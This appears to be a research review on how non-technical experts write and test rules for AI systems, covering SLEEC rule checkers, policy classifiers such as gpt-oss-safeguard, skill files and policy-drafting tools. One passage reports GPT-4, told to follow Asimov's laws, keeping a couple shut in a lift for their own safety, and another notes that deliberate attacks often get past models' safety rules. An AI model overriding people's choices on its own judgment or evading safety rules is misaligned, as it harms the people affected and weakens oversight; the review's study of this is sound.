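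Calinescu and colleagues give an example with two rules that each seem sensible alone. If the robot finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call within two minutes. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at 12:01. The fire rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04, so the robot must break one of them. If the alarm sounds at 12:03 instead, the robot can obey both rules by calling between 12:04 and 12:05. The rules clash only when the alarm sounds within about two minutes of the fall, which a lawyer reading them one at a time could easily miss.

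Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. If the fall and the alarm both happen at 12:00, the ban ends at 12:01 and the robot has another minute to call. The rules no longer conflict, but the robot still waits for up to a minute in a burning house because the user refused help for a fall. Lifting the ban whenever the alarm sounds would also remove the conflict, and most people would probably prefer it. Calinescu and colleagues' account of the finished robot gives the smoke alarm priority. The software can check that the rules are consistent after either change, but people have to choose which change to make.

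One tool finds such conflicts by following possible sequences of events, minute by minute, until it reaches a point where no action is permitted. Another, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and uses a program called a solver to search for situations that meet given conditions. It checks each rule for redundancy by searching for a situation that breaks that rule but obeys all the others, and the rule is redundant if none exists.

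To find gaps, people first have to write down what they are worried about, for example that a user lies on the floor for ten minutes and nobody comes. The solver then searches for a way this could happen even though the robot obeys every rule. It can also search for useful behaviour that the rules make impossible, which is how it found the ban on helping an unconscious person. It can't find a gap that nobody has thought to describe. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in all conceivable circumstances. They list the question of when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem.

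### How non-technical people fared

The checking software does not account for what the words in a rule mean. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to send the user a warning. Most people would see that a muted robot can't deliver a warning. The software treats muting and warning as unrelated events that can happen together.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RAINCOAT to deal with this. One part of it, LLM-San, uses a language model to suggest which events exclude, imply or precede each other, then removes suggestions that contradict one another. For example, a door can't always close before it locks if the two always happen at the same moment. The people who wrote the rules then accept or reject the remaining suggestions.

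An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the suggestions for nine systems, including care robots and a drone that looks for diseased trees. They accepted 53 of the 103 suggestions as correct, but only 6 of the 25 for a self-driving car. Even so, the accepted suggestions revealed 13 new faults, all in rule sets that researchers had already checked. Six were rules that the system could never follow without breaking another rule. A current language model might make fewer bad suggestions, but experts would still have to review its suggestions.

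Feng, Marsso and colleagues also asked two pairs of people to write rules from scratch. A philosopher and a psychologist worked without guidance on an app for patients with chronic lung disease and wrote 19 rules, with no conflicts or redundancies. A lawyer and a doctor used RAINCOAT's guide to eliciting rules, but not its automatic checks, to write 57 rules for a robot that supports people with dementia. Their rules covered more of what the system could do, but included 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, and were too many to check by hand.

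The pairs then swapped systems and used the whole method. They produced 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot, and removed every fault the software found within three rounds. So with support, people without technical training could write consistent rules, but it took them at least twice as long as using the guide alone.

The trial was very small, and each pair worked on a different system each time, so the system may explain part of the difference. The participants also co-authored the study, though they did not help develop the method. Nobody tested whether patients would be better off under the finished rules.

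Later tools have concentrated on making the software easier to use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which six specialists from fields such as law, medicine and philosophy, together with two engineers, wrote 233 rules and found 40 faults in them. Much of their frustration came from the software rather than the ethics. They mistyped names or forgot to define an event, and the program did not show them where the error was. When it found a conflict, it listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered.

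The new version completes and checks what people type and leaves out irrelevant values. All four people who tried both versions resolved faults faster with the new one. The psychologist's time to resolve a conflict fell by more than half, and the doctor's by about a quarter. But each person worked on different examples with each version, so some of the gain may come from easier examples. For gaps, the new version lists existing rules that might be relevant. This helped when it listed three rules, but with nine it was little better than reading through everything.

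*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain rule conflicts in ordinary words. In one example, one rule requires a robot to call for help within two minutes of a fall, but another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The original checker reports this conflict as a string containing the fall, the emergency level and a row of clock ticks. The new tool describes the situation, names the two rules and suggests two repairs.

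Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair sets of rules with deliberate faults, with and without suggestions from a language model. With the suggestions, each group fixed all four faults, one in 12 and a half minutes and the other in the full 25 minutes allowed. Without them, each group had fixed only two when time ran out. Both groups did the assisted task first, so practice can't explain the better result, though tiredness may have slowed them on the second task. The participants found the suggestions helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax. A plausible suggestion could also lead people to accept a repair that is consistent but unwise, like the one-minute wait in a fire, but the trial did not measure this.

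Even a clear and consistent rule may not show what its writers wanted. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep this information by starting from goals. Each goal records the value behind it and the law or standard it comes from, and software translates the goals into SLEEC rules. The researchers applied the method to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health, and the software found a conflict that arises when a patient withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is still tracking her outdoors. Because the rules come from goals, the people involved can see that they have to choose between respecting her consent and monitoring her health.

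For the lawyers in the first section, such a record would show whether they wanted accurate answers or wanted people to see a lawyer. They would still depend on developers, because the example goal includes a definition in formal logic, which most lawyers would need an engineer to write. The method has also been demonstrated only once.

### Enforcing rules on a working robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, a separate layer of software that makes a robot follow a consistent set of rules. It monitors the robot's situation, determines which rules apply and sends the robot the corresponding instructions. People can load a new set of rules while the system is running, without rewriting the robot's own control program.

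One example is a robot that coaches patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are and what they would prefer. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

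In 750 randomly generated situations, the software chose the required response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But the researchers gave it the facts of each situation instead of relying on the robot's perception. The test therefore shows that the software applies the rules correctly when it has the right facts. A real robot would have to recognise that a patient is in pain, and the software would follow the wrong rule if the robot misjudged this.

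The four "domain experts" who reviewed the rules were computer science researchers who had published on SLEEC. They improved the wording and pointed out missing principles, but they were not nurses or physiotherapists, who might have objected to a robot that responds to a tired patient with encouragement.

A nurse could draft a new rule for this robot, but someone would have to translate it into a formal model before loading it. This process is less direct than Labwizard's, where the pathologist's ticks are enough. Automating more of the translation could narrow the difference, but engineers would still have to write the code that turns sensor readings into facts such as "the user is not exercising" and carries out responses such as "alert the nurse".

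Experts would also have to make sure that the robot can follow the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes its current task before dealing with an emergency. A checking tool showed that, if the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot would call for help after five minutes instead of four. The engineers had to change the robot, although the rule itself was fine.

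### Testing against past cases or against other rules

The SLEEC tools found the conflict between the fall and the fire in advance because they search through combinations of events, including ones nobody has experienced. A cornerstone case would have revealed it only after both had happened to the same person. Finding conflicts in advance matters most where mistakes are rare and serious.

The SLEEC tools would not detect a badly chosen number. If the pathologist set the limit for high potassium far too high, her rules could be consistent while the system missed patients in danger. Comparing the system's conclusions with real patients' results would expose the mistake, provided the patients resemble those it will be used for later. A laboratory that has tested only adults may still have rules that are wrong for newborns.

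The checks also require different things from an expert. Comparing two patients is close to a pathologist's ordinary work, while an expert resolving a SLEEC conflict has to imagine a situation, work out why the rules conflict and decide which should take priority. The trials show that doctors and lawyers can do this, but it takes longer and a good explanation helps. A team could use both methods, checking a new rule for conflicts before release and adding exceptions when real cases go wrong.

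### Why conversation is harder

Both checks could be useful for the legal chatbot. Suppose the lawyers write a rule that it must ask where the user lives before answering a legal question, and a charity for victims of domestic violence adds a rule that it must never ask this of someone hiding from a violent partner. A SLEEC tool could find the conflict before anyone in hiding used the chatbot. With ripple-down rules, the charity could add an exception after seeing one conversation go wrong.

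A conversation has no named fields. A user might say that she is in hiding, or she might write "he doesn't know we moved". A program could list thousands of differences between her conversation and an earlier one, but most would just be different words. Before an expert could select the difference that matters, someone would have to decide that "user is in hiding" is a fact worth recording and build a way to detect it.

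Researchers have applied ripple-down rules to language tasks that were narrow enough. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) uses them to recognise how a question is built and turn it into a structured query. This task involves selecting among known patterns, not judging whether a reply would put someone at risk.

Written instructions for a language model are also harder to test than ripple-down rules. A ripple-down rule produces a fixed comment, so a stored case gives the same result every time until somebody changes the rules. A language model's answers vary, so one good answer to an old question does not prove that the next will be good, and developers have to run each test case several times.

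SLEEC tools are also hard to apply to replies, because they work with a limited list of actions. A robot either calls emergency support or doesn't, but "give legal information" could mean almost anything from explaining a word to telling someone to miss a court date. Even a perfectly consistent set of rules guarantees nothing about a model that doesn't reliably follow them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) makes a similar contrast between older software agents and those that run on language models. Designers of the older systems could prove that certain bad outcomes would never occur, provided the agents followed the rules. Agents built on language models rely more on implicit norms that depend on language and context.

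Developers could avoid some of these problems by putting explicit rules outside the model. A separate program might label each conversation with facts such as whether the answer depends on local law, whether the user has named a place, and whether a draft reply contains a deadline. Experts could then write rules about those labels, and a filter could hold back any reply that breaks them. The lawyers could change the rules themselves, and the checks described here would work on those rules. But developers would have to build the labelling program and measure how often it is wrong. The lawyers would also control only what the labels describe, so their rules could stop a reply that gives a deadline too early but could not make the model explain tenancy law well.

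## Instructions in plain language: prompts, policies and skill files

A language model can apply a rule to ordinary text that nobody has sorted into fields. If the legal chatbot's instructions mention people hiding from a violent partner, the model may apply them to a user who writes "he doesn't know we moved", although no programmer wrote code to detect that phrase. Domain experts can therefore write instructions much as they would for a junior colleague. But a junior colleague or a developer can ask what a sentence means, while a model usually picks one interpretation and replies without asking.

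### Where the text goes

Editing the system prompt changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The model receives the prompt in every conversation, so the prompt is a good place for short rules that may matter at any time.

Skill files suit longer procedures that are needed only for some tasks. They are written for agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks by opening files, running programs and searching. A skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a one-line description and instructions for a type of task. The folder may also contain reference documents and small programs. The agent uses the descriptions to choose a skill, and only then loads its full instructions. A law firm might have a skill described as "Use when a tenant asks about getting a deposit back", with steps for finding out where the property is, when the tenancy ended and what the landlord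 has said.

An expert's text can also serve as the policy for a filter. A second model reads the policy together with a message or draft reply, and labels the message or reply as allowed or not.

### When the text conflicts with the maker's rules

The company that makes a model trains its own rules into it before anyone else writes a prompt. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own replies using written principles, and Anthropic trains it on the revisions. A model then picks which of two replies fits a principle better, and Anthropic trains on those choices too. OpenAI also trains its main models on its safety policies. A lawyer who edits the system prompt cannot delete these rules, because they are in the model's weights.

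Makers also train models to rank the texts they receive. Markers in the input separate the system prompt from the user's messages, and training rewards replies that follow the higher-ranking text when two texts conflict. The maker's rules usually come first, then the system prompt, then the user's messages. The legal chatbot should therefore still ask a user where she lives, even if she tells it to skip that question.

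Suppose the lawyers have chosen the strict version of their rule, under which the chatbot gives no help until it has a location. A user writes that her former partner is breaking down the door. If the maker has trained the model to direct people in danger to the emergency services, it will probably do so without asking where she lives, and the lawyers would presumably be relieved. A drugs charity might be less happy for the maker's rules to take priority. It might want its chatbot to tell users which doses are most dangerous, while the maker's rules forbid any talk of doses. The charity's staff know more about overdoses than the maker does, but rewording their instruction would not reliably make the model follow it.

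The ranking is a trained tendency, so it can fail in either direction. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that many deliberate attacks get past models' safety rules, and that agents often apply even simple rules inconsistently. Some makers therefore also run separate filters, which a system prompt cannot switch off.

When a chatbot doesn't follow an expert's instruction, it is hard for her to tell why. The wording may be unclear, another instruction may have weakened it, or a rule set by the chatbot's maker may have overridden it. If a rule overrode it, she could spend an afternoon rewording the instruction with no effect. A developer who has read the maker's published rules might spot the problem sooner.

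### Bringing your own policy

Online platforms have long used programs called classifiers to detect harmful posts. To build one, a team labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under some policy, and the program learns the difference from them. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so the team has to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a written policy and a piece of content, then produce a decision and the reasoning that led to it. Editing the policy changes what the models look for. OpenAI had built a similar tool for its own use and trained it by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. It published the weights of the gpt-oss-safeguard models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them.

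OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into four parts. For the jurisdiction rule, the lawyers might fill them in like this:

| Part | What belongs there | What the lawyers might write |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the model must do and how it must answer | Return 1 if the draft reply breaks this policy and 0 if it does not |
| Definitions | Short explanations of key terms | A full response states a deadline, an amount of money or a form to file |
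| Criteria | What breaks the policy and what does not | Not allowed: a full response before the user has named a place. Allowed: general principles |
| Examples | Short cases of both kinds, close to the borderline | "Deadlines vary from state to state" is 0. "You have 30 days to claim" is 1 |

Lawyers could do most of this work, and some of it resembles drafting a contract. OpenAI advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which policy takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested that the best length for a policy is 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may cause errors, and adding more policies to the same prompt makes the model slightly less accurate.

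OpenAI addresses the release to developers, who provide the policy and decide what to do with the model's decisions. The guide lists "Policy Crafters" among the intended users, people who want to test where to draw a line and generate examples, but it also explains how to start the model from a command line and send it requests in code. The lawyers could write the whole table, but someone else would have to run the model, pass it each draft reply, and program the chatbot to withhold the reply when the answer is 1.

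Once a developer had built all that, the lawyers could make many later changes alone. OpenAI describes policy teams comparing alternative definitions on live traffic without retraining. If the lawyers could edit the policy file themselves, adding "the name of a court" to their definition of a full response would be direct adaptation.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the new models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform publishes. In OpenAI's own tests, the new models did better than its much larger gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once, and slightly worse on a public set of chatbot conversations. The policies in these tests came from OpenAI, which has years of practice writing them, so the results don't show how the models would handle a lawyer's first attempt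 at writing one.

Developers also find it difficult to write the policy. OpenAI says that defining the particular risks to teenagers is one of developers' biggest challenges, and has since released six ready-made policies on topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful ideas about the body. The policies work with gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. Osprey, a program from the open-source safety tool developer ROOST, can apply simple rules first and pass only the doubtful cases to gpt-oss-safeguard.

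One of the teenage policies uses examples to settle borderline cases. It allows users to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, unless they want it for a dangerous online challenge. It also forbids a reply that offers "safety-first steps" for piercing an ear with a needle, even though the wording sounds responsible. A nurse who has treated infected piercings could supply more examples like these without knowing how the model works.

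### How much skill files help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that written procedures can improve an agent's work. Its 87 tasks come from fields including science, finance and software engineering, and most would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with one or more skills and a program that checks the result. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and its surrounding software, running each task three times with the skills and three times without.

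Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. The gain was 16.2 points in an earlier version of the study, which used other models and a slightly different set of tasks. In that version, skills added only 4.5 points in software engineering but 51.9 in healthcare. Models have probably learned a lot about programming in training, which would leave less for a skill to add.

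In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the United States Geological Survey's standard method, which uses a particular probability distribution, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could already do the calculation, but without the skill they did not pick the method that a hydrologist would consider obvious.

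Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills and found that the harmful skills often prescribed one correct but laborious method without explaining when a simpler one would do. Experts could easily make this mistake, because professional standards often require the laborious method. The longest skills added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones, but only five tasks had skills that long.

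The skills in the study were also unusually good. The researchers gave skills from public collections a score out of 12 and chose theirs from the top quarter. Those skills averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills overall, so a typical skill from the internet would probably help less.

### Who wrote the skills

These results would be stronger evidence that domain experts can adapt AI systems directly if people without technical training had written the skills. Li and colleagues do not describe the professional backgrounds of the 142 people who submitted tasks, but most could probably program, because each submission had to include a packaged computing environment, a working solution and code to test the result. To meet these requirements, a hydrologist who could not program would have needed a partner who could.

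People may not have written all the skills. The organisers used detection software and human reviewers to check that people had written the task instructions, but did not check who had written the skills. They reviewed the skills for errors and usefulness, and call them "curated".

The contents of the most helpful skills suggest how experts and programmers might divide the work. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, good skills named the right data source and its quirks, described the exact file format required, or included a program with sensible settings. An expert could describe the data source and its quirks from experience. The flood skill also gave the exact commands for a statistics library, which many hydrologists know but most lawyers would not. However, about 60% of the public skills that the researchers could download are a single text file, so many people already write skills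 without including programs.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) may give more direct evidence. Its tasks come from domain experts in materials science and biology, who also supply the skills they use. So far the paper describes only the design of the test. Since many scientists in these fields write code, even good results might not carry over to lawyers or social workers.

### Skills that models write and revise

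A domain expert would need neither a programmer nor much practice if a model could turn her rough notes into a good skill. In early tests of model-written skills, Li and colleagues had one agent write skills for a task and a fresh agent use them. The agents using these skills had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills.

Poor writing explains only part of the fall. In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers inspected with two of the three systems, the second agent never opened the new skills. With the third system, the agent sometimes spent so long writing that it ran out of room for the task. But some skills were misleading. One listed the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the next agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. This case is not clear-cut, though, because the organisers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

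Later researchers have improved such skills by revising them. The method in *SKILLREVISE* (2026) runs an agent with a skill, uses the task's own test to find what failed, and rewrites the part that seems responsible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 36.05% of tasks without a skill, 39.53% with a skill written in one go, and 61.63% after up to three revisions. These figures are not directly comparable with those above because the set of tasks has changed, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains.

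The method also keeps the best version it has tried and stops once the agent passes, so some of the gain may come from having several attempts at the same task. It needs a test for correct answers before it can start. For the legal chatbot, someone would first have to write a program that distinguishes good legal information from bad, which is harder than writing the skill.

*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) revises skills without a test. It runs an agent with and without a skill, and a language model compares the results and proposes changes. One round of revision raised the pass rate of model-written skills from 32.5% to 41.6%, closing roughly half to two-thirds of the gap to the curated skills. Almost all of the gain came from agents finishing more tasks, while the share of finished tasks with correct results hardly changed.

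So the revisions seem to have fixed practical problems that stop an agent from producing anything, which a programmer might otherwise have fixed. This could suit domain experts, who could write down what a good answer requires and leave the practical repairs to a model. But both methods started from model-written skills, so they have not shown what would happen to an expert's draft. An automatic revision could make the draft work more smoothly but remove, without notice, a condition that the expert cared about.

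### Finding the right skill

In most of these tests, the agent had only the skills for its task. Real agents may have to choose from a large library, and may also carry over memories from earlier work. *SKILLREVISE* cites research in which poorly matched skills often brought little improvement. *SkillBuffBench* will compare agents given the right skill with agents that must pick it from a library.

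Agents often ignored skills even in the easier conditions of *SkillsBench*. They used a skill supplied with the task in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and software. One version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used a skill in 54% of runs. It passed 68.7% of those, compared with 52.8% of all its runs with skills available, but the tasks on which it used a skill may have been easier.

The agent's choice of skill depends heavily on the one-line description. A tenant who writes "she won't give me my money back" mentions neither a deposit nor a landlord, so an agent might pass over the law firm's skill. If the lawyers broaden the description to "any dispute about money", the agent may apply the steps for deposits to an unpaid invoice. An expert who checks only the instructions would miss these errors. Gautam and colleagues treat them as a separate kind of fault, because a skill with excellent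 instructions can still do harm when an agent uses it in the wrong conversation.

### The model as interpreter

When the lawyers gave their rule to a developer, she had to decide what a "full response" was. Putting the same rule into a prompt lets experts change the system without a developer, but its behaviour still depends on how the model interprets their words.

He et al. told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and it made two opposite decisions that the first law could justify. That law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A deadly virus was spreading outside, and a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, on the grounds that holding them any longer risked doing more harm than good.

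To measure how often this kind of ambiguity matters, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They asked five smaller models with public weights whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. Answers differed in more than 85% of conversations for a rule about recognising universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

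These rules are much vaguer than the lawyers' jurisdiction rule. Many of the conversations probably had little to do with them, and it is hard to say whether helping with a spreadsheet shows a desire to benefit humanity. The models would therefore probably agree more often about the jurisdiction rule, though even that has at least two reasonable readings.

Suppose a user says that she lives in Texas and that her old landlord in Ohio has kept her deposit. Under the rule, the chatbot must "require the user to indicate their jurisdiction" before responding in full. Her mention of Texas satisfies the rule's literal wording, so the chatbot may go on to explain Texas law. But the lawyers wanted to protect people from relying on the wrong law, and Ohio law almost certainly applies here because the flat is there. A model that follows the purpose of the rule would explain Ohio law, or at least ask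 which state the flat is in.

The two readings also differ when a user asks what a tort is. Under the literal reading, the chatbot must ask where she lives before answering fully, but under the other it can explain the word without asking, because the basic idea doesn't depend on her location.

Lawyers have argued over this choice for generations. Textualists give most weight to a statute's words, and purposivists to its purpose. He et al. found that the five models generally favoured broader readings, closer to purposivism, though this varied by model and rule. The lawyers therefore could not safely assume that a model would take either approach.

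A developer could also get the Texas case wrong. If she built the chatbot to look up the law of whatever state the user named, it would make the same mistake every time, so the lawyers could find it with one test and she could correct it in one place. A model may handle the case properly for one tenant and get it wrong when another phrases it differently. But the flexibility that makes its answers inconsistent also lets it help the woman in hiding, whom no developer's list of phrases would have covered. Which arrangement is better depends on whether unforeseen cases or inconsistent answers do more damage.

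### Can experts fix this by rewriting?

Supporters of written instructions can reply that people can inspect the text. The lawyers can read a policy, but they could not find their rule in a fine-tuned model's weights, and most could not read a developer's code. If the chatbot gives the tenant Texas law, the lawyers can add a sentence to the policy: "For a tenancy, the jurisdiction is the place where the property is." Tenants' groups could also read the policy and object to it.

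That is an advantage, but the lawyers first have to discover the problem. They knew what they meant by "their jurisdiction", so rereading the sentence would probably not have shown them the other meaning. They would need to see replies to cases like this one, which the drafting tools in the next section are meant to provide. The reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard could help, for example by showing that the model treated Texas as the relevant state. However, a model generates its reasoning the same way as any other text, and that reasoning may not reflect everything that produced the decision. It can suggest where the problem is, but the lawyers would still need to test a corrected rule.

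The fault may also lie outside the text. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet skill that tells an agent to use a yellow background for assumptions. The agent chooses a pale yellow that the skill's author did not want. If the skill said only "yellow", the instruction was too vague, and the author should add the code for the exact shade. If it already gave the code, the agent failed to follow a good instruction, and rewriting that instruction can make it worse. The lawyers could likewise make a clear rule worse if they kept changing it because a model occasionally ignored it.

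Making a rule more consistent can change what it requires. In a second experiment, He and colleagues had a model reword five rules so that different ways of interpreting them would lead to the same judgement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the interpreters say that a reply complies and the rest say that it does not. Entropy is 0 when they all agree, about 0.72 when one of five dissents, and 1 when they split evenly.

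One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version barred replies that "promote or condone" them. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply that describes torture neutrally breaks the original rule and satisfies the new one. It is easier to agree that a reply does not praise torture than that it opposes torture strongly enough. He and colleagues accept that better agreement does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention.

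The lawyers could run into the same problem. A rule that the chatbot must ask every user for their state before saying anything would be very easy to apply consistently, but it would turn away the woman in hiding and annoy everyone who wanted a definition.

Clarifications also lengthen the policy. The lawyers would soon need another sentence for users with homes in two countries, and others for online purchases and for people who have moved during a dispute. Each would be sensible, but together they could push the policy past the length OpenAI recommends. In the tests described in the first section, Yang and colleagues also found that models follow each requirement less reliably as more are added to a prompt.

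Stating the rule's purpose may make some of these sentences unnecessary. The lawyers could write that the rule is meant to stop people acting on the law of the wrong place, and that the chatbot should ask when it is unclear which law applies. This would cover both homes and purchases. When He and colleagues told the five models which interpretive approach to use, the models usually agreed more often, but the approaches that worked differed from rule to rule. The lawyers would therefore have to test whether a statement of purpose works for their rule.

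They would also have to repeat the trial when the firm replaces its model. Different models can respond differently to the same rule, so a new one may go back to explaining Texas law to the tenant with the flat in Ohio, even though nobody has changed the policy.

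## Interfaces for drafting and testing behaviour without code

The lawyers whose chatbot applied Texas law to a tenant with a flat in Ohio could fix their policy with one sentence, but only after seeing the reply. To catch such an error, someone has to think of a tenant who lives in one state and rented in another, or find one in real conversations. Developers look for such cases when they test. People without that training tend to try one conversation, correct what went wrong and move on. Two research tools, PolicyPad and Botender, are meant to help them test more thoroughly by putting the instructions, a working model and a set of sample conversations in one place.

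### Stopping after one good reply

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives an early account of this habit. According to Chuniversiteit's summary, *How laypeople try (and fail) to design LLM prompts*, ten people without AI expertise tried to improve a chatbot that listed ingredients and cooking steps. They had to make it behave like a professional chef teaching an amateur, using jokes and analogies and checking that each step was finished.

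Most participants chatted with the bot until it made a mistake, such as a humourless reply, then ended the conversation and added an instruction like "Make some jokes". If the next reply was funny, most considered the problem solved. If one or two attempts failed, they gave up, often concluding that the bot couldn't do what they asked, and they seldom tried other wording. The software included a screen for testing a prompt systematically, but nobody used it.

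They also treated the bot like a human trainee. Some mixed instructions for the bot with recipe steps for the cook and expected it to tell them apart. Two seemed to think it would remember earlier conversations. These assumptions are reasonable with a person. So is stopping after one success, because a trainee who has understood a request once will usually remember it the next day.

Models have improved a lot since 2023, and some of these difficulties have probably become smaller. But careful authors still get results they could not have predicted by reading their own instructions. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) describes a community college chatbot that questions physics students without revealing whether their answers are right. A list of forbidden praise phrases made the chatbot praise students more, and a single worked example in the prompt turned up in unrelated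 conversations.

Cho found such faults by running more than 40 conversations with invented students, including one who abandons a correct answer and one who pastes in text from another chatbot. Cho needed eight versions to make the replies to right and wrong answers look alike. Other faults may remain, because no real students have used the chatbot and Cho wrote both the invented students and the rules for scoring them.

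People with less practice using AI may also miss visible failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) finds that less expert users tend to accept what a system gives them. More fluent users encounter more failures, because the way they work makes failures visible, and they recover from them more often. A lawyer who is new to chatbots may still notice at once that a deadline is wrong. She is less likely to notice a problem outside her legal expertise, such as an instruction that affects conversations it was never meant for.

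### Writing rules without seeing their effects

PolicyPad, which produced the lawyers' jurisdiction rule, grew out of workshops where experts had no model to test. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine experts in clinical mental health to write rules for how a model should answer people seeking help. Feng and colleagues attended and took notes. The experts sorted sample questions into categories, then drafted rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar ones and voted on them.

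One rule was that the model should not minimise a user's feelings. A therapist can sometimes help by minimising them, but the group doubted that a model could tell when to do so. Nobody could then check whether the model followed the rule or had begun to treat every bad day as a crisis. One expert pointed out that a rule that sounds good may have unexpected consequences. The experts all had internet access and could have tried their rules on a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do so. They may have been too busy with the workshop tasks, or may not have known that some chatbots accept custom instructions.

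The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, which made less use of their clinical knowledge. They drew on it more when they responded to sample conversations. After reading a message from a user with dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking how safe the user felt on a scale from zero to ten. A third would ask what the user could afford, so that the model could suggest a community clinic. Like the pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules, the experts found it easier to respond to a case than to state general principles.

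### Editing a policy and testing it at once

PolicyPad looks like an ordinary shared document, but the policy a group writes in it becomes the system prompt for a model, Llama 3.3. Each member also has a private sidebar of scenarios, which are short conversations ending in a reply from the model. After changing a sentence in the policy, an expert can ask for a new reply to see the effect. She can also write the user's next message, for example to see how the model responds to an angry user.

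When the group saves a version of the policy, PolicyPad generates a new reply for every scenario and keeps the earlier replies for comparison. Members can try out wording in a separate block, which everyone can read but which doesn't affect the model's replies.

If an expert dislikes a reply, she can bring it into the shared document, where the group can rewrite it. A second model then suggests a rule that would make future replies more like the rewritten one. This helps when experts have knowledge they can't easily put into words. The second model also checks each saved policy against a short list of criteria, such as clear wording and a basis in professional practice. The group can overrule its assessment.

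Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, who worked in eight groups. Each group also used a simpler editor, which had the same model in a sidebar but no built-in scenarios, suggested rules or quality criteria. The groups had 25 minutes with each tool to write either rules about the model's tone or firm limits on what it may do. The researchers varied the order of the tools and which task was paired with each. They prepared five scenarios for each task, but experts using the simpler editor could see only the users' opening messages, in a separate document.

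The main measure was how many of the rules were novel. The researchers compared each rule with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies for their models and with principles from an earlier study of legal experts. GPT-4.1 screened the rules using three differently worded prompts, and two members of the research team made the final decision on those it classified as novel under all three. They judged 51.9% of the rules written with PolicyPad to be novel (40 rules), compared with 18.2% of those written with the simpler editor (10 rules). These figures imply totals of about 77 and 55, so the groups also wrote more rules with PolicyPad.

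Some of the novel rules clearly reflect professional experience. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer questions about what a user can do, but to refer the user to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. A mental health group wanted it to give crisis contacts with little surrounding text. Another wanted it to explain early on that the conversation is not confidential, and then check whether the user has questions about this.

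But a novel rule isn't necessarily a good one. The experts also rated policies by other groups in their field, on how well the policies covered important issues and how far they agreed with them. Ratings were high for both tools, with no significant difference between them on either measure. The study therefore gives no evidence that PolicyPad led to better policies, though with only eight groups it could easily have missed a modest difference.

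Novelty was hard to judge. The two researchers' first, independent decisions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled most of their differences by discussion and counted the two rules they could not agree on as not novel. The gap between forty and ten is large enough that a few wrong decisions would not reverse it, but the exact percentages are less certain.

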